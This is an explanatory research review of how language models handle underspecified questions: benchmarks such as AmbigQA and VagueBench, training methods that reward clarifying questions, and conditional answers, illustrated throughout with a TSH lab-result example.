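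Some of the models did better when they were forced to ask more questions. When the researchers rejected any answer given before the third question, Qwen3-30B's success rate on problems that lacked three facts rose from 27.5% to 53.2%. GPT-5-mini's rate hardly changed because it seldom stopped asking early.

The standard prompt also reminded models that the information might be insufficient. Removing this reminder lowered the smaller models' scores by up to 14 percentage points but had no measurable effect on GPT-5-mini. Patients don't usually add such a reminder, so the smaller models probably do worse in everyday use than they did with the standard prompt.

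On the logic problems, models that named the right missing facts before their first question were more likely to succeed, even if that question was about something else. General remarks that more information was needed had almost no relationship with success. In the TSH case, "I'd need the laboratory's range" is therefore a much more promising sign than "I'd need more context". A model may also notice a gap without asking about it, as *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found for ambiguous requests.

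### Missing facts in medical cases

For the medical part of MT-InfoSeek, Huang and colleagues took 59 diagnostic decision trees from textbooks and guidelines. The tree for pelvic pain, for example, includes how long the pain has lasted, the result of a pregnancy test and what a surgeon sees through a laparoscope. The researchers hid the last one to four steps of a path through the tree. The model could ask about the hidden facts before choosing a diagnosis or the next step in care. In some versions, the list of possible topics included 10 or 20 irrelevant ones.

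| Model | Correct with one fact hidden and no irrelevant topics | Correct with four hidden and 20 irrelevant topics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 79% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75% | 62% |
| GPT-5-mini | 72% | 53% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 44% | 25% |

Gemini 3 Flash did best on the medical task, even though it often stopped early on logic problems. Results on puzzles are therefore a poor guide to which model will ask good medical questions. Models were more accurate when they asked about more of the hidden facts. They were also more accurate when they asked in the right order, because an early finding can determine which test makes sense next.

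Models sometimes made errors even after asking for the missing information. When one fact was hidden, GPT-5 asked for it 93.5% of the time but got only 79% of cases right. Models were more accurate when they could consult all 59 decision trees, but they still made mistakes, so gaps in medical knowledge explain only part of the errors.

A language model simulated the patient, and 7% of the 200 replies checked by hand were clearly wrong. The hidden facts were symptoms, risk factors and findings, so the test measures how well models pursue a diagnosis, which is a different skill from noticing that a result has no reference interval.

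*MedClarify* (2026) reports that missing information raised diagnostic errors by up to 10–15 percentage points even in leading models, and proposes asking follow-up questions specific to each case. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), researchers altered 100 multiple-choice medical questions by removing either the correct answer or the context needed to find it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 recognised the problem about 80% of the time in each condition and confidently chose a wrong answer in the rest. However, one of the options stated that the answer or the information was missing, and the prompt pointed this out, a hint the model doesn't get when someone types in a TSH result.

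A developer can also use separate software to find the missing information. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes a system that uses a knowledge graph, a database of linked medical facts, to list the explanations that fit a patient's question and find a missing fact that would distinguish them. The system obtains that fact if possible, then passes the clarified question to a language model. This is close to searching for a sufficient set, and it leaves a record of why the system asked. But the system can only find gaps that the graph covers. If the graph had no entry for assays, the system would miss the main gap in the TSH question, just as Lab-AI's factors left out the laboratory.

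### Simulating the user's replies

Finding a sufficient set requires knowing the rules that connect the facts. Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Clarify When Necessary*, propose a method called Intent-Sim that doesn't need them. It estimates how uncertain the user's meaning is by having the model play the user:

1. The model reads the request and writes one clarifying question.
2. It writes ten replies that a user might give.
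3. A second, smaller model groups replies that mean the same thing.
4. The program calculates how evenly the replies are spread across the groups.
5. If the spread is high enough, the assistant asks the user the question. Otherwise it answers directly.

The measure of spread is entropy. If a share *pᵢ* of the replies falls into group *i*, then:

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*

Entropy is zero when all the replies mean the same thing, and it rises as they divide more evenly. In one of Zhang and Choi's examples, a user asks for a French translation of "There, on the trunk". The clarifying question is what type of trunk the user means. Of the simulated replies, 60% describe part of a car and 40% describe a storage chest, which gives an entropy of 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two groups. For a question about Whitney Houston's Grammys, 80% of the replies mean awards she won and 20% mean nominations,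 so the entropy is 0.72 bits and asking is less urgent.

A simpler method is to have the model answer the original request several times and measure how much the answers differ. But the answers may differ either because the request has several meanings or because the model doesn't know the answer and is guessing. A clarifying question helps only in the first case. Intent-Sim is meant to separate the two cases by measuring how much the user's likely replies to that question would vary. This variation should stay low when the request is clear, even if the model doesn't know the answer.

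Four of the questions used earlier show what each measure would ideally pick up:

| Question | Model's own answers | Simulated replies | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| What alcohol limit did Singapore propose in July 2026? (asked of a model trained earlier) | Scattered | Mostly agree | A web search |
| When did the Giants last reach the playoffs? | Split | Split between two teams | Asking which team |
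| Is a TSH of 4.5 normal? | Split | Split between manufacturers | Asking for the printed interval |
| Is a TSH of 12 normal? | Agree that it is high | Split between manufacturers | Nothing, since every reply leads to the same answer |

The last row shows a weakness in using Intent-Sim for underspecified questions. If the simulated users named the four manufacturers equally often, the entropy would be 2 bits for both TSH results, and the assistant would ask about the manufacturer even when the reply couldn't change its final answer. Zhang and Choi assume that each reply leads to a different final answer, which is true of the Giants question but not always of a blood test.

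A developer could fix this by having the model answer the request once for each simulated reply and measuring the entropy of the final answers. For a TSH of 12, the answer is "high" under all four manufacturers' intervals, so the entropy is zero. For 4.5, the answer is "high" under one and "normal" under three, so the entropy is 0.81 bits. This method would detect whether the missing fact affects the answer, but it depends on the model using the correct interval for each manufacturer.

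Both versions also depend on the model asking a relevant question in the first step. If the model doesn't know that assays differ, it might ask whether the user feels tired, and it would then learn nothing about the laboratory from the spread of replies. Simulated users may also differ from real ones, many of whom would reply that they don't know the manufacturer.

Zhang and Choi tested Intent-Sim on question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another, using GPT-3 and two Llama 2 models. In four of six combinations of model and task, it was the best of four methods at identifying requests where clarification would improve the answer. Its scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the signal was weak. In Intent-Sim's best result, GPT-3 was allowed to ask for clarification on 30% of factual questions and gained 49% of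 the improvement that came from asking about all of them, compared with the 30% it would have gained if the questions had been chosen at random.

GPT-3.5 wrote the comparison's clarifying questions and replies in advance, with access to the possible meanings. The comparison therefore measures whether Intent-Sim picks the right moments to ask, not whether the model's own questions are good. Newer models might simulate users much better.

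### Judging a question by its wording

The approach that takes the least computation is to have a model classify the question as complete or underspecified. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle used a Qwen model with four billion parameters to classify 3,824 questions this way. From the results, they estimated that 16% to 53% of the questions in standard collections are underspecified.

The low end of that range is less reliable than the high end. If the classifier's 23% error rate applied equally in both directions, it would mark 23% of questions as underspecified even in a collection where every question was complete. It marked only 16% of TriviaQA, so it must make fewer false alarms there, and the 16% figure can't establish how many TriviaQA questions actually lack information. Under the same assumption, the true share in FRAMES would be about 56%, close to the measured 53%.

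GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly worse on the questions that the classifier had marked as incomplete. The missing context might have caused the errors, or those questions might just have been harder. To find out, the researchers had one model add the missing details to each marked question and the other answer the rewritten version. The classifier then rated 64% to 86% of the rewritten questions as complete, depending on the dataset and which model did the rewriting.

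Scores mostly rose. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, GPT-4o's score for word overlap with the expected answer rose from 37.0% to 57.3%, and Gemini's rose from 38.8% to 50.0%. On TriviaQA, GPT-4o's score improved, but Gemini's fell slightly, from 76.0% to 74.4%.

However, the rewriting model had seen the correct answers, so it may have added hints to the questions along with context. Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle therefore describe the gains as an upper bound. An assistant can't rewrite a patient's question this way, because it doesn't know the answer in advance. For the TSH question, the missing detail is on the patient's laboratory report, and a model that has detected the gap still has to get that detail from the report.

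## Why models answer instead of asking, and training to change it

A model could often get the interval it needs for the TSH question by asking the user. But models rarely ask, even about questions they classify as ambiguous when told to check for ambiguity.

### Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

Su and Cardie measured this gap in *Knowing but Not Showing*. They gave ten models 1,000 search questions from AmbigQA, a collection in which human annotators had marked each question as having one meaning or several. The models had to answer each question in one condition and judge whether it was ambiguous in the other.

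Eight of the ten models recognised 60% to 80% of the 575 ambiguous questions as ambiguous. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 55% and GPT-4 only 15%. But when given the questions to answer, seven models answered more than 95% of them directly, and the other three answered 86% to 93% directly. GPT-4o recognised 80% of the ambiguous questions but asked for clarification on only 0.5%. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked most often, at 4.9%.

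These figures overstate how well the models recognized ambiguity, because the models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. GPT-4o did so for 62% of the clear questions. Qwen2.5-14B flagged 70% of the ambiguous questions and 68% of the clear ones, hardly better than chance. Claude 3.5 Haiku rarely asked for clarification, and did so slightly more often for clear questions than for ambiguous ones. The researchers had also told the models to answer directly, which may have discouraged them from asking.

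Su and Cardie sorted the missing context into six categories, plus "other" for the rest:

| Category | What is unclear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The time | Who was the president? |
| Identity | Which of several things with the same name | Who is Ben Stone? |
| Version | Which edition or remake | Who played Annie? |
| Scope | The level of detail | Where did fighting happen in WWI? |
| Semantic | The meaning of the words | What is the flower of the dead in Spanish? |
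| Locale | The country or region | When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018? |

When models explained why a question was ambiguous, they cited shared names more often than human annotators did, and scope much less often. They looked for a second meaning in the words and tended to miss questions that were too broad.

Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them more accurate but even less likely to ask for clarification. Average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but no model asked more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of asking fell from 2.3% to 0.3%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's halved. A passage that contains an answer apparently makes the question look answerable. A health assistant that retrieves a standard TSH range could have the same problem, because the range would seem to answer the user's question.

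Most of these models date from 2023 and 2024. (One table in the appendix labels the Claude models as Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which came out in 2025, so those two may be newer than the paper's text states.)

Newer models also rarely ask. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, created a test called VagueBench by removing information from 250 complete requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4 asked a question in response to 10.8% of the vaguest requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.6%. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, found that models in real chat logs were three times less likely than humans to start a clarification.

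### Research agents

A wrong assumption wastes more work when the model takes many steps based on it. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which run a series of searches and then write a long report with citations.

In a study of what people leave out of their questions, three junior researchers used a language model agent for two weeks and rewrote their questions until they were satisfied. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first version lacked. The first version lacked the scope (such as the place, period or population) in 45% of these cases, precise terminology in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%. Some first versions lacked more than one of these.

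The team then removed the same kinds of detail from three collections of research questions and graded each report against what the complete question asked for. The table shows the results when all three kinds of detail were missing. Each range covers the three collections.

| Agent | Fall in score | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 36–63% | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
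| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 26–65% | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 40–60% | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

One question was about using nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu's report shifted towards patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The citations generally remained as accurate as before, so a reader who checked them would not discover that the report had answered a different question.

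In three of four comparisons, agents that stated an assumption lost more than those that didn't notice a gap. As Wen and colleagues suggest, agents may recognise a gap mainly when it is large, and a large gap is harder to fill by guessing. The comparisons therefore don't show that stating assumptions makes reports worse.

DR Tulu's low rate of asking also has a technical explanation. Its public version can't hold a conversation, so users had to submit each revised question from scratch, and asking would not have helped it. GPT-5.4 asked most often, but an agent that stops to ask produces no report to grade, so part of its drop in score may come from asking questions that would have helped a real user.

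### When the user's reply doesn't help

Real users may reply vaguely, change the subject or refuse to say more when asked to clarify. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang et al., 2025) tested ten models on 6,120 simulated dialogues with six types of user. Each dialogue begins with an ambiguous request, and the model chooses whether to ask or answer, then chooses again after the user replies. The model should answer if the user has been precise or has refused to clarify, and ask again if the reply was vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong.

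The models responded to about 53% to 89% of the opening requests with a clarifying question, far more than in the other studies, probably mainly because the test presented asking as one of two options. The table shows how often four of the models made the correct choice after the user's first reply.

| Model | Precise reply (should answer) | Vague reply (should ask again) | Refusal (should answer) |
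|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | 95% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 96% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 82% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97% | 37% | 73% |

When users refused to clarify, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked again 85% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked another question after 63% of precise replies. Only the small Qwen model clearly tended to answer too soon. Luo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models ask too little, and that the problem gets worse as a conversation goes on. They base this on a sharp fall in accuracy after the first turn.

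That fall seems to come mostly from the scoring method. The second-turn scores almost exactly equal each model's accuracy on the first turn multiplied by its accuracy on the second. For Qwen2.5-7B, 87.4% × 57.9% = 50.6%, which is the published figure. A dialogue therefore seems to count as correct only if every choice so far was correct, so the score would fall even for a model that was equally accurate on every turn.

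The rules about when to ask again are also debatable. A person with a TSH of 4.5 might reply, "I'm not sure, I only have the number." The test would probably class this as vague and require another question. A good assistant might instead explain how the answer depends on the laboratory, without asking again, but the test doesn't allow for that.

### Why a guess scores better than a question

The leading explanation for why models answer too readily is that training scores one reply at a time. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good replies. They then use preference training:

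1. The model writes two or more replies to the same request.
2. A human rater, or another model acting as one, chooses the better reply.
3. Training makes the preferred kind of reply more probable and the rejected kind less probable.

A rater comparing two replies judges the conversation only up to that point. Suppose one reply tells the user that a TSH of 4.5 is normal and the other asks for the range on the laboratory report. The first looks complete, and it is correct if the rater has Abbott's interval in mind. The second contains no answer, and the rater never sees the better answer it would have led to. Over thousands of comparisons, training rewards guesses whenever they happen to be right and gives questions little reward. An automatic grader that compares each reply with a fixed answer is stricter still. It always gives a question zero, so any guess with some chance of being right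 scores higher on average.

*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) offers this explanation as speculation. The most direct evidence comes from *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023). It examined UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that developers use for preference training, and found questions in 18.4% of the rejected replies but only 13.8% of the preferred ones. Training on this data would slightly discourage a model from asking questions. However, the count included all questions, not only clarifying ones.

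They also tracked a small model, Mistral 7B, through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. At ten points in each stage, the model took the supporter's part in conversations between people seeking emotional support and those helping them. The researchers compared when the model and the human supporter asked questions. Supervised fine-tuning did not clearly change how well they matched. The match got worse as preference training went on, with a correlation of −0.78 between training progress and agreement on clarifying questions. Models that other researchers had trained on human ratings showed a similar decline.

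This only partly supports the explanation. Preference training made the model's timing less like a human's, but it didn't clearly make clarifying questions rarer. They appeared in 0.5% of the model's turns before preference training and 0.9% after it, a difference well within the margin of error. The figure for the human supporters was 3%. Questions that followed up on something the person had said fell from 20% to 16%. *STaR-GATE* (2024), an early attempt to train models to ask, also attributes the lack of questions to preference training, but it relies on work by Shaikh's group, so it isn't separate evidence.

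There are other possible causes:

- **Few examples to imitate.** Only 12% of the conversations in UltraChat, the dataset that Shaikh and colleagues used for supervised fine-tuning, contained any question from the assistant.
- **Failure to notice.** A model can't ask about a gap it hasn't detected, and the models in Su and Cardie's study were poor at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones.
- **Instructions and interfaces.** Some prompts demand an answer, and some products can't take a reply.
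- **Users' preferences.** Raters may be right that many people would rather have a quick answer, in which case the training reflects what users want.

Instructing a model to ask questions can make it ask more often without making it much better at choosing when. When Zhang, Bao and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-27B such an instruction, its rate of asking on the vaguest requests rose from 2% to 47%, which they take as evidence of a hidden ability. But the rate on complete requests also rose, from 2% to 43%. If preference training had merely suppressed the skill, the instruction should have restored it, so the model seems to lack judgement as well as willingness. In the emotional support study, an instruction nearly quadrupled the number of follow-up questions GPT-3.5 asked, to 50% more than the human supporters, but it still often asked them at different points than the supporters did.

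### Scoring the conversation that follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi's remedy is to score a clarifying question only after the user has replied to it and the model has answered. They call the resulting comparisons double-turn preferences.

Suppose four people each ask whether a TSH of 4.5 is normal, and their lab reports list the reference intervals of Roche, Siemens, Abbott and Beckman Coulter, respectively. The correct answer is "slightly high" for the person with the Roche interval and "normal" for the other three. The table shows how many of them have the correct answer after the first reply and by the end of the exchange.

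| Opening reply | From that reply alone | By the end of the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, that's normal." | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| "That's slightly high." | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| "What normal range does your report show?" | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

If only the first reply is scored, a clarifying question scores lower than even an answer that is wrong for three of the four people, but it scores higher if the score is based on the final answer. For a TSH of 12, "That's high" is correct for all four people, and so is the answer given after a clarifying question. Zhang, Knox and Choi break this tie in favour of the direct answer, so training would teach the model not to ask in this case.

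The experiments used requests from AmbigQA and a related set of search questions. Each simulated user had one of the known answers in mind. For each request, a model wrote six clarifying questions and one direct answer, and another model replied to the questions as each user would. The researchers ranked the seven options by the share of users who ended up with the answer they expected, then used those rankings for preference training.

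The first experiments used models trained to always ask a clarifying question. The main measure was the F1 score, which combines how many of a model's answers were correct with how many of the expected answers it gave. Llama 3, with eight billion parameters, scored 24.8 when it answered directly and 31.5 after supervised fine-tuning on clarifying questions. Adding preference training with an ordinary single-reply scorer gave 30.9, while using double-turn preferences gave 36.5. Double-turn preferences also beat the single-reply scorer by four to six points on two other small models. These results show that a scorer that sees only one reply is poor at distinguishing useful questions from useless ones. They don't show that such a scorer stops models from asking, because every option in the comparison was a question.

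Some of the gain may not come from clarification. Llama 3's score also rose, from 31.2 to 42.9, on questions with only one meaning. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help a model recover a correct answer in general. Another possibility is that the simulated users, who knew the answer, gave hints. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can narrow the possible answers without stating the correct one.

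Models that could choose between asking and answering did less well. The Llama 3 version asked for clarification on about 57% of the questions and scored 29.1. The Llama 2 version agreed with human annotators about which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. It did better on clear questions that it could answer correctly, answering 62% of them directly, compared with 55% at random. So the training taught these models to ask useful questions, but not much about when to ask them.

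### Later methods and their limits

Later researchers extended the idea to longer conversations. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores each reply by simulating where the conversation might go next. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) adds a separate reward for the information each clarifying question obtains. A second model, kept fixed during training, measures that information, so the standard can't change as the first model learns.

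DialogGRPO, the training method that Zhang, Bao and colleagues tested on VagueBench, maps out possible conversations in advance. At each point, a strong model that can see the missing facts proposes several questions, and a simulated user replies to each. The reward for a question is:

R = Q + α × min(*n*, *n*_max)

*n* is the number of new facts that the reply reveals, *n*_max caps the credit for any one question, and α sets how much each fact is worth. *Q* is the average value of the conversations that could follow. Each conversation's value is based on how well the final answer covers what the user wanted, minus a penalty for each turn. The model learns to favour questions that score better than the alternatives at the same point in the conversation. A question that reveals nothing scores below average because it wastes a turn.

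| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asks about the vaguest requests | Asks about complete requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the best simulated conversations | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| DialogGRPO | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The model asked often when facts were missing and rarely when they weren't, a much better result than prompting achieved. Most of the improvement came from imitating good conversations, and the more elaborate reward added a few points. The final answers' coverage of the user's needs also rose, from 0.38 to 0.67 on a scale from zero to one for the vaguest requests. Without *Q*, coverage was 0.60, so looking ahead helped the model choose questions.

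The skill carried over only partly to other material. On AmbigQA's ambiguous questions, the trained Qwen model asked 16% of the time, up from 1%, and a Gemma model trained the same way asked 34%. AmbigQA's questions look complete until someone thinks about them, unlike VagueBench's vaguest requests, which are short fragments that look incomplete. "My TSH is 4.5. Is that normal?" is more like an AmbigQA question, so the AmbigQA result is probably a better guide to how such a model would handle it.

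Luo and colleagues also got good results without training a model. Their method, ClarifyAgent, divides the decision into steps, such as listing the missing facts and guessing what type of user is replying. It raised Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy on their test from 71% to 88%, whereas Intent-Sim, which simulates possible replies, lowered it to 62%. But ClarifyAgent chooses from the same six types of user that the test contains, an advantage it would not have with real people.

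Simulated users are a weakness of nearly all this work, because they know the missing fact and supply it when the model asks the right question. Making them less forthcoming doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that agents trained with users who revealed less served such users no better than agents trained with forthcoming users. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) also trained its assistants on simulated conversations, but tested them with real people, measuring the quality of the results and the burden on the user.

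### Health assistants

Developers can also reward a model for asking a question without simulating the rest of the conversation, by giving points for the question in the marking scheme. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test made of realistic health conversations, does this. Physicians wrote criteria for good replies, and a grading model checks which ones each reply meets. The score is the points earned as a share of the maximum. The test has 48,562 criteria in total, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

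One of HealthBench's seven themes is context-seeking, which *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes as noticing that important clinical details are missing and asking for them. A reply that asks for the interval on the laboratory report could therefore earn points on HealthBench that it would lose on an ordinary quiz.

Overall scores rose quickly, from 0.32 for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 0.60 for OpenAI's o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. These scores combine all seven themes, including emergencies and health care in different countries, so they don't show how much better the models became at asking. OpenAI has also reported that failures to adjust for global health context fell from 13.7% with GPT-4o to zero with the thinking version of GPT-5, but adapting advice to the user's setting is a different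 skill from asking for a missing fact.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, less often failed to seek needed context than older models or physicians did. Physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these replies with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 replies in total. The text of the announcement doesn't include the failure rates for GPT-5.5 Instant or the physicians.

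The physicians in this comparison were writing chat replies, which is not how they normally work. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had acknowledged this limitation when it first compared models with doctors on HealthBench. In a clinic, a doctor can ask a question and hear the answer seconds later. A doctor writing a single reply to a stranger has an incentive to make it as complete as possible, much as a model does in preference training. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.5 Instant asks for context more reliably than earlier models, but much weaker evidence that it does so better than a doctor seeing a patient.

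It also doesn't contradict the low rates of asking on VagueBench, which tested the slightly older GPT-5.4 on everyday requests. VagueBench counts each opening reply as either a question or an answer. A reply that compared a TSH of 4.5 with the usual limits and then asked for the printed range might count as an answer, while a panel of physicians could credit it for seeking context.

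## Answering without asking: assumptions, conditional answers and ranges

Even a model that has learned to ask clarifying questions must sometimes answer immediately, because the product doesn't allow a reply or the user doesn't know the missing fact. The model should first check whether that fact would change the answer. If it would, the model can be open about what's missing by stating an assumption, giving a conditional answer or giving a range.

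### When the verdict doesn't depend on the laboratory

Suppose that the user's laboratory prints either Roche's interval for TSH (0.27–4.20 mIU/L) or Abbott's (0.35–4.94), and the model doesn't know which.

- A result from 0.35 to 4.20 is inside both intervals, so it is normal at either laboratory.
- A result below 0.27 is low at either laboratory, and one above 4.94 is high at either.
- For results between 0.27 and 0.35, or between 4.20 and 4.94, the two intervals disagree. Only these results, which include 4.5, need the missing fact.

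The same check works for any number of intervals. If *x* is the result and each interval runs from a lower limit *L* to an upper limit *U*, then:

- *x* is normal under every interval if max(*L*) ≤ *x* ≤ min(*U*)
- *x* is low under every interval if *x* < min(*L*), and high under every interval if *x* > max(*U*)
- otherwise the verdict depends on the laboratory

This is enough to answer most TSH questions. Under the log-normal curve used earlier, which assumes Abbott's interval is exactly right, only about 3% of healthy people have a result that is normal by Roche's interval but not by Abbott's, or the reverse.

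The rule shows how laboratories would label a given number, but not what a different laboratory would find in the same blood. A TSH of 3.5 from Abbott's assay is inside both intervals, but the same blood would give about 4.9 on Roche's higher-reading assay and count as high. Kalaria and colleagues tested patients on both companies' assays, and only 44% got matching results. Lorde and colleagues describe a similar study of 100 people with an underactive thyroid, in which the choice of assay could have changed the decision about the levothyroxine dose for 14%. A reply can therefore say "your laboratory would call this normal", but not "any laboratory would find your TSH normal".

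### Which intervals to compare

Adding an interval to the comparison can widen the undecided zone but can never narrow it. *Reference Intervals for Serum Thyroid-Stimulating Hormone* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) lists 18 published intervals with upper limits from 2.12 to 6.80, and discusses a Chinese national interval of 0.74–7.04. The table shows how the undecided zone changes as a model considers more of these intervals. The last column uses the same log-normal curve.

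| Intervals compared | Normal under all of them | Undecided | Healthy people with an undecided result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roche and Abbott | 0.35–4.20 | 0.27–0.35 and 4.20–4.94 | 3% |
| Those two, Siemens and Beckman Coulter | 0.55–4.20 | 0.27–0.55 and 4.20–5.33 | 11% |
| Those four and one German study (0.25–2.12) | 0.55–2.12 | 0.25–0.55 and 2.12–5.33 | 31% |
| Those four, all 18 published intervals and the Chinese one | 0.74–2.12 | 0.25–0.74 and 2.12–7.04 | 42% |

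Including one unusual study nearly triples the share of undecided results. A TSH of 2.5 is well inside all four manufacturers' intervals, but a model that included the German study would answer that it depends on the laboratory. If it used the whole list, it would give that answer to about two in five healthy people, and the answer would be almost useless.

Some reference intervals are accurate but describe the wrong group of people. Beyter and colleagues calculated a TSH interval of 0.41–7.44 on Abbott's assay for women with thyroid antibodies, an early sign of autoimmune thyroid disease. If a model considered this interval alongside Roche's and Abbott's standard ones, its answer for a TSH of 6 would change from high to undecided, because the comparison would include people whose thyroids may already be starting to fail.

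Whether an interval is relevant can also depend on the user. *Reference intervals for thyroid-stimulating hormone in the adult Lebanese population* reports upper limits that rise from 4.37 at ages 18–30 to 6.15 over age 80. A model should leave out the interval for people over 80 if the user has said they are 25. If the model doesn't know the user's age, that interval might matter, but only if the user's laboratory prints separate limits for older people.

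Leaving out too many intervals causes the opposite error. A model that checked only the Siemens, Abbott and Beckman Coulter intervals would find 4.5 inside all three and call it normal everywhere, which is wrong for anyone whose laboratory uses Roche's. Even the four manufacturers' intervals don't cover every case. The Lebanese study compared its results with a manufacturer's interval of 0.40–4.0, under which a TSH of 4.1 is high.

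A reasonable compromise is to include the intervals that laboratories near the user are likely to print for someone like them. A model recalling the limits from memory should also leave a margin for error. If each of the four manufacturers' limits could be off by 5%, the undecided zone at the upper end would run from about 4.0 to 5.6.

### Stating an assumption

When the result is in the undecided zone, a model can pick one interval and say so:

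> "I'm assuming your laboratory's upper limit for TSH is about 4.2 mIU/L, which is common. By that limit, 4.5 is slightly high. If your report shows a different limit, that one applies instead."

This gives the user a clear verdict and a way to correct it. It is also short, which matters when the question has several parts and the laboratory's limit affects only one of them.

The assumption helps only if the user can check it, so it should be about the printed limit and not the manufacturer. Even knowing the manufacturer may not be enough to determine the limit. In the studies that Wang, Li and their co-authors collected, upper limits found with Roche's assay alone ranged from 3.70 in Hong Kong to 7.04 in mainland China.

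The assumption may also be a poor one for the user. When Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions, the agents' searches contained more words found in neither the question nor any document they had retrieved. The agents seem to have filled the gaps from their training. A model that does this with TSH would probably assume the limit most common in its training text, which may not be the most common one where the user lives.

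Finally, users may remember the answer but forget the assumption it depends on. Someone who reads the sample reply may later tell a relative or another chatbot, "My TSH is slightly high." A stated assumption is therefore safest when one possibility is much more likely than the rest, as with the boiling point of water but not the TSH question.

### Giving a conditional answer

A conditional answer keeps the verdict and the condition together:

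> "If your laboratory's upper limit is below 4.5, your TSH is slightly high. Otherwise, it is within the laboratory's range. The limit should be next to the result on your report. Upper limits of about 4.2 to 5.3 are common."

The four manufacturers' intervals lead to only two possible verdicts, so the reply needs only two branches. The branches depend on the printed limit, not the manufacturer, so they are correct for every laboratory, including those whose intervals were not in the model's training data. Only the reply's last sentence relies on the model's memory.

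Some long answers mention several possibilities without saying when each applies. "A TSH of 4.5 can be normal or slightly high" is true, but it doesn't help a user decide which applies to them. *CondAmbigQA* (2025), which introduces a set of test questions for conditional answers, criticises earlier work for trying to cover every interpretation without stating the conditions for each.

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a small Qwen model to pair each answer with its interpretation. In one example, a user asks a database to "show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers, so the model should return two searches and label each with its interpretation.

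Saparina and Lapata train their model with a reward that depends on how many valid answers a request has. If there are several, the score is the share of them that the model gives. If there is only one, the score is the share of the model's answers that are correct. For a TSH result of 4.5, a reply that gave only "high" would score one half, and a reply that gave both "high" and "normal" would score one. For a TSH of 12, giving both would score one half, because "normal" is wrong at all four manufacturers' limits. The model learns to list alternatives when they exist and otherwise to give a single answer. It covered more of the valid answers than the methods they compared it with, on both conversational questions and database requests.

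*Chain of Condition* describes a more compact form for questions about official policies. *Chain of Condition* (2024) defines a complete output as an answer *a* together with the set of conditions that the user hasn't mentioned:

A = (*a*, C⁽ᵘ⁾)

If the set of conditions is empty, the answer is "deterministic"; otherwise it is conditional. For a TSH of 2.0, the output would be "normal" with no conditions, provided the laboratory uses one of the four manufacturers' intervals. For 4.5, it would be "normal, provided that your laboratory's upper limit is at least 4.5". This is shorter than spelling out both cases, but the user has to work out what follows if the condition fails.

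Conditional answers become unwieldy when several facts are missing, since three independent yes-or-no facts can produce eight branches. Saparina and Lapata limit their model to five branches and suggest that a clarifying question may be better when there are more. Many branches may lead to the same answer, though, and a model can merge those.

Extra reference ranges can also distract readers. *Improving the Understanding of Test Results by Substituting (Not Adding) Goal Ranges* describes an experiment on results that were above the standard range but within the patient's own treatment goal. People understood such a result best, and found it least discouraging and urgent, when the display showed only the goal range. Showing both ranges helped less, apparently because people had trouble ignoring the standard one. A reply that lists four manufacturers' intervals may be distracting in a similar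 way. Once the user has given the printed interval, the model should stop mentioning the others.

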